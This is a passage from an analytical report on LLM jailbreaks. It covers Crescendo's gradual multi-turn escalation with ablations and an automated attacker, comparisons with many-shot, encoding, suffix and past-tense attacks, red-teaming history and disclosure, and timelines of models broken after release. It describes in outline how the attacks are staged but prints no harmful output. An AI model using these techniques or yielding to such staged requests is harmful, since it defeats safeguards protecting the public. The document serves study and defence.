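To find out what each step contributes, the researchers left out or changed some of the messages in a short conversation that had got Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English swearing, the second for a history of one particular word, and the third for a paragraph "using it". Llama 2 usually began a refusal with "I" and an agreement with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of these two openings to measure refusal and success.

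| Messages sent | Chance that the model agrees to the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, then history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, then the paragraph | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last refers to the word directly instead of as "it" | under 1% |

The attack depended on its seemingly casual opening question. Without that question, the model had a 36.2% chance of complying with the second message and, if it did, a 17.3% chance of complying with the third, so the sequence would work only about 6% of the time.

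In the last row, the model had the same conversation history but still refused almost every time once the request was explicit. This complicates the researchers' suggestion that a model eventually produces enough related text to override its safety training. The history seems to have helped mainly by letting the attacker ask for something without naming it. If so, a safeguard might work better if it first restated the latest message with every "it" filled in, then judged the result.

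The researchers also fed the model's second answer back to it one sentence at a time, and after each sentence measured the chance that it would write the paragraph. The chance mostly rose as the text grew. It fell when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial, presumably because that gave the model a reason to refuse. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the chance still rose to 100% without it. Removing other influential sentences gave similar results, so no single sentence was responsible.

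These results come from one conversation with one model about a mild offence, and the measure covers only the first word of the reply. They are decent evidence that earlier turns can change a model's decision, but the exact percentages would probably be different for a request for a weapon.

### Tests by hand

In the main manual test, the researchers tried ten tasks on seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT-4, two versions of Google's Gemini, Claude 2, Claude 3, and the 70B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They made up to four attempts at each task. When a model refused and the chat interface allowed editing, they usually edited the message and resent it, which removed the refusal from the conversation.

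The attacks succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, although two of the answers set off a filter on Gemini's output. The only failure was with Gemini Ultra, which did not provide a recipe for methamphetamine.

The tasks varied greatly in seriousness, from drug recipes and racist propaganda to a profane rant about inflation and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife. Getting a model to write the rant shows that its safety training failed, but gives little evidence about whether the same method would help a criminal.

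### The automated version

The researchers then used GPT-4 to automate the attack. Their program, Crescendomation, reads the target model's latest answer, writes the next question and withdraws any question that the target refuses. Another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. This judge sometimes acknowledged that an answer completed the task but still marked it as a failure because it broke safety rules, so a further copy of GPT-4 checked the judge's reasoning. The researchers also read the highest-scoring answers.

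They compared the program with four other attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection Zou and colleagues wrote for their suffix attack. PAIR has a language model rewrite a single prompt until it works. Contextual Interaction Attack (CIA) and Chain of Attack (CoA) use several messages, and CIA plans its questions in advance.

| Attack | Form | GPT-4: average | GPT-4: at least one success | Gemini Pro: average | Gemini Pro: at least one success |
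|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Conversation | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | Single prompt | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | Single prompt | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| CIA | Conversation | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| CoA | Conversation | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The "average" columns show the share of runs that succeeded, and the "at least one success" columns show the share of requests for which at least one run succeeded. The researchers ran every attack except CoA ten times per request, and they ran CoA with its default settings.

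The paper's abstract reports that Crescendo performed 29–61% better on GPT-4 and 49–71% better on Gemini Pro. Readers could easily take these for percentage points, but they express the gap as a share of Crescendo's own score. Against PAIR on GPT-4, for example, the gap is 16.2 points, and

$$\frac{56.2-40.0}{56.2}\approx 0.29.$$

Crescendo led rival attacks by about 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. Two of those rivals also use conversations. Over the two that use a single prompt, it led by 16 and 19 points on GPT-4 and by 47 and 50 on Gemini Pro.

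Even these margins depend on what counts as one attempt. A Crescendo attempt was a conversation of up to ten rounds, and it succeeded if any answer completed the task. A many-shot attempt was one long prompt. On GPT-4, ten many-shot prompts succeeded on 86% of requests, while a single Crescendo conversation succeeded 56.2% of the time. For Gemini Pro the figures were 88% and 82.6%. So if an attacker could send only ten messages, many-shot prompting might have been the better choice. The version tested was also probably a weak one, because the researchers could not obtain the original harmful examples and used replacements from another dataset.

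Crescendo's advantage is mainly that its messages look innocent. An ordinary question about history is harder to recognise as part of an attack than a prompt containing a hundred harmful dialogues or an optimised suffix.

The results were similar on 100 requests drawn at random from HarmBench. Crescendo succeeded in 63.2% of runs against GPT-4 and at least once on 91 of the requests, compared with 38.9% of runs and 70 requests for many-shot prompting.

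### How gradual the escalation was

The program also attempted the researchers' own list of 15 tasks on five models, and the paper reports the fewest turns needed for each success. About two-thirds of the 75 combinations of model and task took two or three turns, and three never succeeded. In 13, a single message was enough, without any escalation. Most of these involved opinion pieces, such as a blog post calling climate change a hoax, for which a well-chosen first question may have been enough.

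Claude 3 took more turns to jailbreak on some of the serious tasks. The quickest successful attack took seven turns for the methamphetamine recipe and five for a toxin, compared with two and three for GPT-4. Claude 3 and Llama 2 also refused more often than the other models on most tasks.

Withdrawing refused questions helped the attack considerably on some requests. Without this ability, the program still got GPT-4 to write the political blog post every time, but it struggled to get a white nationalist manifesto. Allowing twenty rounds instead of ten made up for only part of the difference. The finished transcript makes the attack look gentler than it was because it leaves out every request the model refused. A company that keeps a record of withdrawn messages would have more evidence of the attack than is available to the model.

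Model size seemed to make no difference. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B were about equally vulnerable, which the researchers had not expected. Cipher attacks worked better on stronger models because weaker ones could not read the ciphers. But even a small chatbot can follow a conversation, so gradual escalation may not require a similar minimum level of capability.

Crescendo is also hard to include in a standard safety test. The researchers took questions that had worked on one model and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Many still worked, but usually less well than questions written for those models, and on the hardest tasks the success rate dropped almost to zero. Some of the questions referred to answers the new model had never given. So a developer who replays a fixed list of old conversations will underestimate the danger, and needs a human or automated attacker that responds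 to what the model writes. According to Russinovich and colleagues, the benchmarks of the time tested only single messages. They released Crescendomation as part of Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit so that other teams could run it.

### People compared with programs

Crescendomation failed on nine of the 100 HarmBench requests, but the researchers then completed all nine by hand. They had also got Llama 2 70B to write the manifesto by hand-written prompts, which the program never did. The automated scores therefore understate what the method can do.

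In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people use conversations to attack defences that automated single-message attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. The human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench. They also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from models that had gone through "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove it. The resulting collection contains 537 successful jailbreaks and 2,912 messages, an average of about 5.4 messages per jailbreak.

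Unlike the programs, the people could hold a conversation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from their skill and how much from the extra turns. The Crescendo results suggest that both matter, since an automated attacker did well with several turns and people using the same method did even better. Either way, a defence can score very well on the usual automated tests and still fail against a patient person.

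### Defences that read the whole conversation

Russinovich and colleagues tested two defences that surround each of the user's messages with a reminder to behave safely. On GPT-4, the reminders made some of the harder tasks, including the toxin recipe, more difficult for the attacker, but had little effect on the political blog post or the knife fight. Giving the attacker more rounds and more chances to reword a question partly restored the attack's success. A similar warning had worked well against a many-shot attack in one experiment, but nobody had adapted that attack to the warning, whereas Crescendomation adapts to every refusal.

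The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their own employer three months before publishing. They shared examples and the program, and offered to help with fixes. None of the companies asked them to delay publication, and one worked with the researchers to improve its filters.

Microsoft changed its own products, including the Copilot assistants, and adapted its input filters to examine the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. Microsoft reports that giving its existing detectors this longer text, without otherwise improving them, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". If so, the detectors could probably already recognise the harmful pattern but had not been given enough of the conversation. However, Microsoft gave no success rates and did not say how often the new filter stopped harmless conversations. This matters because a history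 student and an attacker may begin with the same questions.

Microsoft also described an "AI Watchdog", a separate detection system trained on examples of attacks. Because it doesn't take part in the conversation, it can judge the text without the gradual influence that the conversation has on the model writing the replies.

An output filter can check an answer without analysing the conversation that led to it, since the homework assistant's final answer is recognisably an essay whatever the pupil typed. Russinovich and colleagues recommend such filters but note that misinformation is hard to identify from the text alone and that an attacker can disguise telltale words with altered spelling. They also suggest training models on Crescendo conversations, and advise anyone who builds a product on a language model to assume that someone will eventually jailbreak it.

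More than a year later, in July 2025, two of the three researchers were still pessimistic. Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's report that reading the whole conversation had helped a great deal. Perhaps they were counting only defences that stop the attack, not those that make it less likely to succeed.

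Chen and colleagues' result for gradual escalation on GPT-4o gives some support to their view, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the newest models.

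## Who found each class and whether it had been foreseen

Several of the people who found these jailbreaks worked for companies that build or sell language models. For most of the classes, there was already a weaker version or a known result that pointed towards the attack.

### The finders and their employers

| Class | Finders' employers | Made public | Some of the first models attacked, with release dates |
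|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings (Base64) | University of California, Berkeley | July 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023), Claude v1.3 (April 2023) |
| Optimised suffixes | Carnegie Mellon University, Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind, Bosch | July 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (March 2023), PaLM-2 (May 2023) |
| Ciphers | Tencent and Chinese universities | August 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Anthropic, with academic co-authors | April 2024 | Claude 2.0 (July 2023), a GPT-4 version of November 2023 |
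| Gradual escalation | Microsoft | April 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023), Claude 2 (July 2023) |
| Past tense | EPFL, a Swiss university | July 2024 | Llama 3 (April 2024), GPT-4o (May 2024) |

The Base64 and past-tense attacks follow the usual pattern, in which university researchers test a company's product. The others fit it less well. Google DeepMind employed two of the six people who wrote the suffix paper, and the attack worked on Google's PaLM-2. Another worked for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is among the people OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* thanks for testing GPT-4. This doesn't mean that he or OpenAI knew about the suffix attack, but OpenAI did have access to people who worked in that field.

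The researchers who published Crescendo worked for Microsoft, which is separate from OpenAI but had helped to release GPT-4, the model they attacked. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for their help in launching the model safely. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

Many-shot jailbreaking is the clearest exception, because Anthropic reported it in its own Claude 2.0. However, Anil and colleagues also broke models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and for those companies it was an outside discovery. Whether a discoverer counts as an outsider therefore depends on which model is being discussed.

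### Publication and discovery

The publication dates in the table are the latest possible dates of discovery. Russinovich and colleagues first posted their paper on gradual escalation on 2 April 2024, but they had reported the attack to the affected companies three months before publishing. If those three months are counted back from the first posting, they had found the attack by about January.

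Anthropic, one of the companies the researchers had told about the attack, announced Claude 3 in March. The researchers then got Claude 3 to complete all ten tasks in their manual test. So gradual escalation was probably a weakness in Claude 3 that Anthropic had heard about before release and had not managed to fix. The same attack on GPT-4, which was already a year old, counts as a discovery after release.

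Papers also change after they first appear, so results for a model in the current version don't prove that the attack had worked on that model by the original publication date. The current version of the Crescendo paper, for example, includes results for Llama 3, which Meta released about two weeks after the paper's first version.

Anyone with access to Claude 2's API could probably have used many-shot jailbreaking for almost nine months before anyone published it. Anthropic released the model on 11 July 2023, and businesses could use it through the API from the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety and coding* (2023). At launch, the model could take 100,000 tokens, more than enough for the longest prompts in Anil and colleagues' main test. A user may have noticed the weakness during those months and told nobody.

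### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-4

OpenAI presented GPT-4 to developers on 14 March 2023, according to *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March, but it had already tested similar versions and spent six months on safety work.

The system card shows two jailbreaks that still worked on the launch version. In one, the user asks the model to answer each question twice, once normally and once as a character that does the opposite. The other uses the system message, a field where a developer sets the model's behaviour, to give the model an extremist's views. OpenAI described the system-message attack as one of the most effective methods at the time, and in its launch post called system messages the easiest way to jailbreak the model.

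OpenAI therefore released GPT-4 knowing of a type of jailbreak that worked, and said so publicly. Developers may likewise have known of some of the classes that outsiders published later. But the card's discussion of jailbreaks describes none of the five classes in this history, and both of its examples are in ordinary English.

OpenAI acknowledged some limits of its testing. It had recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and nuclear risk, most of whom had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this choice probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. It also warned that it had designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English. There was some evidence that they carried over to other languages, but OpenAI had not tested this thoroughly.

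The warning about languages comes close to describing mismatched generalisation. A company that doesn't know whether refusals carry over from English to Bengali has reason to wonder whether they carry over to Base64, but OpenAI did not make that connection in the card. To make GPT-4 harder to jailbreak, OpenAI used data from earlier models and paid people to try to get round its refusals. That data would have helped mainly against tricks users had already tried, and the earlier, weaker models could not read many of the codes that GPT-4 could.

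The copy of the card on OpenAI's website contains a passage, added after March 2023, that readers could mistake for a prediction of cipher attacks. In it, OpenAI says that GPT-4 sometimes let users create images with DALL-E 3 through requests in Morse code that it refused in English, and credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with being the first to identify this publicly. DALL-E 3 did not come out until the autumn of 2023, and the passage is missing from the card as reprinted in the March 2024 version of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Yuan and colleagues had published their Morse code attack on GPT-4 in August 2023, before DALL-E 3's release. Searching old release documents for early warnings therefore requires dated copies.

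### Release documents for other models

Anthropic's documents from this period discuss long prompts mainly in terms of reliability. In an appendix to the Claude 2 card about Claude 2.1, Anthropic said that it had doubled the context window from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, and that the model sometimes missed information in the middle of a long text. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, from March 2024, describes a test in which the model had to find one sentence hidden among other documents. Claude 3 Opus succeeded 98.3% of the time with 200,000 tokens of text. The discussion of long prompts doesn't cover whether they could weaken refusals.

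Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking about a month later. The paper has more than thirty authors and covers experiments on several companies' models, so Anthropic almost certainly knew about the attack when it wrote the card. It may have left the attack out to give itself and other developers time to prepare.

The Claude 3 card may even contain a trace of the attack. When classifiers flagged a prompt as breaking Anthropic's rules, the system added an instruction to respond more cautiously. This resembles the added warning that worked best against many-shot prompts in Anil and colleagues' experiments. But such a warning helps against many kinds of misuse, and Anthropic did not link it to long prompts.

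For Claude 3, Anthropic's testers also held multi-turn conversations, with images as well as text, on subjects such as weapons, fraud and hate speech. They judged 370 of 378 responses from Opus (97.9%) and 375 of 378 from Sonnet (99.2%) to be harmless. These scores are hard to reconcile with Crescendo's success on all ten tasks, unless the testers used a different approach. The model card lists the subjects but gives little detail about how the testers conducted the conversations. If they mostly asked for harmful material directly, the high scores would not be evidence that the models resist gradual escalation.

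Meta gave more detail about methods in its Llama 2 paper, published in July 2023. More than 350 people had attacked the model, and Meta lists hypothetical questions, misspelled inputs and extended dialogues among the methods they tried. The extended dialogues did not necessarily escalate gradually. Llama 2 70B still failed on all ten of Crescendo's manual tasks.

OpenAI described a new kind of jailbreak in its system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. As quoted by The Stack, OpenAI warned that attackers could put part of a jailbreak into an image, where safeguards that search text would miss it. OpenAI tested this by turning known text jailbreaks into screenshots.

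This procedure requires little imagination, since a tester only repeats old attacks in every form of input that the new model can read. If OpenAI had done this with Base64 before releasing GPT-4, it would probably have found the weakness. However, the GPT-4V card came out in September 2023, two months after Wei and colleagues' paper, so OpenAI may have learned the procedure from it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August 2024, almost three months after the model's release and about three weeks after Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their paper on the past-tense attack. Even a clear description of the attack in the card would therefore not prove that OpenAI had found it first.

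Developers have since become more specific about methods. Anthropic has tested Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, with conversations designed to escalate. One began with ordinary advice on a dating profile and moved towards a romance scam. The model helped with the profile but refused three versions of a request to help fake an identity. In another recent document, Anthropic says that universal jailbreaks are the most concerning kind, but "universal" refers to how many questions a jailbreak unblocks and doesn't give testers a particular method to try.

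### Earlier forms of each attack

**Optimised suffixes** have the longest history. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find short strings of tokens that changed a model's output whatever text accompanied them. Some strings made GPT-2 write racist text, and these also worked on a larger version of the model. The main elements of the 2023 attack were therefore already public, but GPT-2 had no refusal training to overcome.

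Carlini and colleagues' conjecture of June 2023 came closer because it covered models that did have such training. Two of them then helped confirm it in the suffix paper. Zou and colleagues wrote on the project's website that similar techniques had appeared before and that any dedicated team could have found theirs.

The suffixes also worked on closed chatbots, which was less predictable and surprised even the researchers. A developer could have expected the attack on open models and still thought that keeping its own weights secret would protect its model.

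Before **encoding** jailbreaks came to light, OpenAI's red teamers already knew that GPT-4 could read and write Base64. Together with the doubts about refusals outside English, this was enough to suggest an experiment. Users may also have shared encoding tricks online before July 2023. Zou and colleagues noted that manual jailbreaks were already circulating widely, but online posts are often hard to date, and a trick that worked once on ChatGPT is much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

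**Many-shot jailbreaking** grew out of attacks that used only a few examples. Anil and colleagues credit Rao and colleagues with proposing such attacks in a 2023 paper, and Zeming Wei and colleagues with studying them in short prompts that October. Zeming Wei's team, which is not the one behind the Base64 attack, had already found that the examples did not need to match the subject of the final request. Yuan and colleagues' cipher prompts had used the same idea in August 2023.

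The remaining step was to use hundreds of examples instead of a few. Researchers had known for years that models learn better from more examples, so this step looks obvious in hindsight. But the published attack used only a few examples and had almost no effect on Claude 2.0, so a tester who tried it on that model might reasonably have moved on.

**Gradual escalation** had a forerunner in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), in which Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers try to draw harmful replies from models over several turns of conversation. OpenAI cited the paper in its GPT-4 system card, and Anthropic cited it for Claude 3, so both companies knew that an attack could take more than one message. Crescendo added the method of small steps and a program to carry it out.

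**The past-tense attack** has no clear forerunner. Three months earlier, Russinovich and colleagues had opened some of their conversations with questions about history, but only as one step in a longer exchange, and they did not test whether changing the tense alone would be enough. Wei and colleagues' theory of mismatched generalisation allows for such a gap in refusal training but gives no reason to try the past tense before many other rewordings. Somebody may have described the attack earlier in a forum post or an obscure paper that has not come to light.

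### Grading the classes

The grades below are based on what people knew before each class was published. A warning counts only if it was specific enough for a tester to turn into an experiment. A class that people could have predicted may still have been hard to prevent.

| Class | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | Published earlier by someone else, in a weaker form | Wallace and colleagues found universal strings in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues predicted that better searches would beat refusal training |
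| Encodings and ciphers | Inferable from known results | OpenAI's testers knew that GPT-4 could read Base64, and OpenAI had doubts about its safeguards outside English |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Published earlier by someone else, in a weaker form | Two teams had proposed or studied the same attack with a few examples |
| Gradual escalation | Partly named in release documents | Meta and Anthropic reported testing conversations of several turns, but did not describe the method of small steps |
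| Past tense | Unforeseen | No earlier description has come to light |

The grade for encodings is the least certain. A dated post from a user who had jailbroken a chatbot with Base64 before July 2023 would move that class to "published earlier". If Wei and colleagues' theory were enough to make the past-tense attack inferable, almost every later jailbreak would also count as foreseen, and the grade would no longer distinguish between classes.

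Four of the five classes had at least a partial precedent. This counts against the simplest version of the imagination explanation, in which nobody had thought of anything similar, and gives some support to the unrepaired-cause explanation, especially for suffixes. The past-tense attack is the best example of a lack of imagination, because the test was easy to run and extra training fixed the weakness once someone had looked. The evidence on many-shot jailbreaking is more mixed. Researchers had the idea in 2023, but seeing its full effect required long prompts and a reason to keep adding examples after the first few had failed.

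### Hindsight and missing records

A forerunner is much easier to recognise after the attack has worked. In early 2023, the reasoning that suggested Base64 also suggested leetspeak, which worked much less well. Wei and colleagues tried many ways of making each request, and most people remember only the successful ones. Someone who thought of changing a request's tense in 2024 would have had as much reason to try the future as the past, but the future tense worked less well.

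A fair test of foresight would count the plausible attacks that failed, and nobody seems to have compiled such a list for models released in 2023. A developer that had written down a hundred reasonable ideas, including all five of these classes, would in one sense have foreseen them, but could still have run out of time before testing the right ones. Very broad warnings are even less useful. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that the model could still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which was true of every class but didn't help testers decide where to look.

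The developers hold most of the records that would settle the matter. The most useful would be:

- dated logs of what red teamers tried on each version before release, including attempts that failed
- the refusal training data, which would reveal whether it contained encoded or past-tense requests
- internal reports of weaknesses, with the decisions that managers made about them
- the messages in which outside researchers first reported an attack

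These records would distinguish cases that look the same to outsiders. If the logs for GPT-4 contained no harmful requests in Base64, that would be good evidence that testers had not thought of the attack or had not yet tried it. Successful attempts followed by failed repairs would support the explanation that the underlying cause had not been repaired. If the training data already included refusals in Base64, the usual account of why that attack worked would need revision.

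Companies have a good reason not to publish a list of working attacks on a model that people are using. At each release, they could instead give an outside auditor a sealed, dated list of the attack classes they know about. If a researcher later published a supposedly new class, the auditor could check whether it was on the list.

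## How quickly new releases were broken

Developers' records are mostly private, but public claims of jailbreaks are dated. Since ChatGPT came out, users, researchers and security firms have often announced within days of a release that they had broken the new model, and one firm says it did so in half an hour. The evidence for these claims ranges from a prompt that anyone could try to a press release alone.

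### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were posting ways round its refusals on social media. The most famous, "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), appeared on Reddit that December. It asked the model to play a character with no restrictions, a case of competing objectives. When a version stopped working, users wrote another. Anyone with an account could check whether a prompt worked by pasting it in and reading the answer.

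OpenAI made the first public claim of a GPT-4 jailbreak, showing two that worked in its launch-day system card. The count of days from release to first claim is therefore zero, the worst possible score. This count partly measures candour, because a company that had kept quiet about the same weaknesses would have scored better.

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. A personal blog post, *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours*, dates the best-known break to 29 May, when a jailbreaker using the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator announced "Godmode", a customised ChatGPT that answered requests the normal version refused. Its conversations used leetspeak, which Wei and colleagues had tried on GPT-4 the year before. OpenAI soon removed Godmode.

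### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny is the best-known public jailbreaker. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), he has found weaknesses in ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Claude, and runs a community of more than 20,000 people on the chat service Discord who develop jailbreaks together. He reportedly began publishing his methods after several companies ignored his private warnings. He has also worked with OpenAI on its safeguards and received money from the investor Marc Andreessen.

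Pliny's posts usually show a model's answers, which is better evidence than a claim alone. But a screenshot doesn't show how many attempts failed first, and a reader without specialist knowledge can't tell whether a dangerous-looking answer is correct. Developers may also dispute the claim, as Anthropic did when Pliny said he had broken Claude Fable 5 within two days of its release, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

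On 24 July 2026, Pliny claimed to be withholding a universal jailbreak method. No independent confirmation seems to be public, so the claim can't be counted as a dated break of any model. It's also impossible to tell whether the method belongs to a new class or combines old ones.

He could support such a claim without publishing the method. A trusted institute could choose a set of harmful requests, watch him use the method on them, and report the success rate. He could also publish a cryptographic hash of the written method, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. If he later released the text, anyone could check that it matched the hash. This would prove only that he had written the method down by the date he published the hash, not that it worked.

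### Launch-day claims from security firms

Several firms that sell AI testing or protection also publicise breaks of new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reported that two such firms announced successful attacks the next day. Both firms used techniques that were already common. NeuralTrust led the model towards the harmful request through a story told over several messages, while SPLX disguised the text of its request.

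SPLX's harshest judgment, that GPT-5 was nearly unusable for businesses, applied to the model without a system message. Part of its criticism was about how well the model served a company's purposes, which has little to do with jailbreaks. UNU's *AI Social Engineering* quotes SPLX as saying its techniques had exposed similar weaknesses in GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok 4. If so, SPLX already had attacks that worked on other companies' models and didn't have to invent one quickly for GPT-5.

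The claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was broken in half an hour rests on a press release from the Seoul firm AIM Intelligence, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026). The firm says it got the model to give detailed instructions for chemical and biological weapons. It dates the model's release to 6 February 2026 and its own announcement to 11 February. It is unclear whether the team worked for 30 minutes or succeeded within 30 minutes of the launch. The firm gives no transcript, number of attempts, outside assessment of the instructions or reply from Anthropic.

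The firm offers an explanation that other researchers could test. It says Anthropic's system card shows that Opus 4.6 refused about 14% of questions on AI safety research, down from about 60%, and that AIM's team used this change to get the model to discuss other forbidden subjects. Jailbreakers have long pretended to have a professional reason for their requests. If AIM is right, a change meant to help genuine researchers made this trick more effective, much as longer context windows made many-shot jailbreaking possible.

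F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Opus 4.6 a security score of 95.93 that May, close to the top of its ranking. F5 sells security products too, but it has no obvious interest in favouring Anthropic. Both results can be true, because a model can resist nearly all of a large set of attacks and still fail against one that a particular team has found.

AIM says in the same press release that it had recently needed less than five minutes to defeat the filters of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025. To demonstrate this, it had the model write a satirical presentation about its own failure. That is poor evidence that the model would give dangerous help, since many models would write such a presentation without a jailbreak. Other testing suggests that the model was weak. In F5's *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails* (2025), Gemini 3 scored around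 50 on security, up from the low 40s for earlier versions but far behind the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The same attacks on four models

The evidence is much better for Grok 4.5, a SpaceXAI model. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), tested it in the week of 13 July 2026, at most about three weeks after its release. The study also ran the same attacks on three other companies' models.

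The team began with 67 techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority, encodings and fixed follow-up messages. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them instead of copying published prompts, because developers tend to block the exact wording of popular jailbreaks. Software then combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same list.

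The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They also estimated how much an attacker using their software would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
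|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal. A tester of similar skill would probably succeed with the first or second attack, so it is believable that a firm could break a weakly protected model in minutes. This result is only weak support for AIM's claim about Opus 4.6, because the same test found no universal jailbreak in Opus 4.8, two versions later.

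The zeros don't prove that no such attack exists. If 0.3% of all the possible random combinations were universal on a model, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be

$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 0.05.$$

A rate much above 0.3% is therefore unlikely, but the full list of techniques allows more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of those would be more than 300,000. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources and tend to work better against well-protected models.

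Three automated judges scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content. The team compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts and found that the judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. The human labellers were red-teaming specialists, not chemists or biologists, so the test doesn't measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker. FAR.AI sent its findings to all four companies before publishing them, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

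F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) gives the ranking some independent support. In August, Fable 5 entered its security table at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But F5 scored GPT-5.5 at 65.35, well down the table, while Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in it.

### The record so far

The dates below are those of the earliest public claim with a reasonably clear date, so an earlier break is possible in every row.

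| Model and release | First dated claim | Evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Within days, by users | Prompts that anyone could try | Role-play |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Same day, by OpenAI | Examples in the system card | Role-play, system message |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | By 29 May, by Pliny | A chatbot that users could try | Altered spelling |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8 August, by NeuralTrust and SPLX | The firms' own reports | Gradual escalation, disguised text |
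| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | By 11 February 2026, by AIM Intelligence | Press release only | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 February, by AIM Intelligence | Press release only | Professional pretext |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, preview 26 June 2026 | 9 July, by OpenAI, reporting UK AISI's tests | Summary in the system card | Not stated |
| Grok 4.5, by mid-July 2026 | 29 July, by FAR.AI | Test with a published method | Combinations of known classes |
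| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | None has come to light | – | – |

The table leaves out Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon for lack of dated evidence that they were broken or that they resisted attack. Astra's empty row is only weak evidence that it resists jailbreaks, because the model had been out for only about five weeks by early October. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is the company's own assessment.

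### What a fast break can show

DAN is the strongest candidate in this record for a new class of jailbreak, at least to the public in 2022. The later jailbreaks whose methods are known used role-play, pretexts, altered text or gradual escalation, and people had described all of these techniques before the targeted models were released.

New classes took longer to appear. The Base64 and suffix attacks became public about four months after GPT-4's release, the past-tense attack two months after GPT-4o's, and many-shot jailbreaking almost nine months after Claude 2.0's. Attacks are discovered before they are published, so the difference in timing between old and new classes is smaller than these dates suggest, but nobody in this record appears to have invented a new class on launch day.

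If a known class of jailbreak breaks a new model within a day, the developer could have known about the weakness but did not repair it adequately. Only a class that nobody had described before can show that the red team lacked imagination, and even then the testers may have had the idea and run out of time.

A weakness may remain unrepaired because no repair existed or because the developer didn't use one. Until recently it was hard to tell which. FAR.AI's comparison helps because two models withstood the attacks that broke the other two. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) claims that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class, and that other companies' products already use defences against that class.

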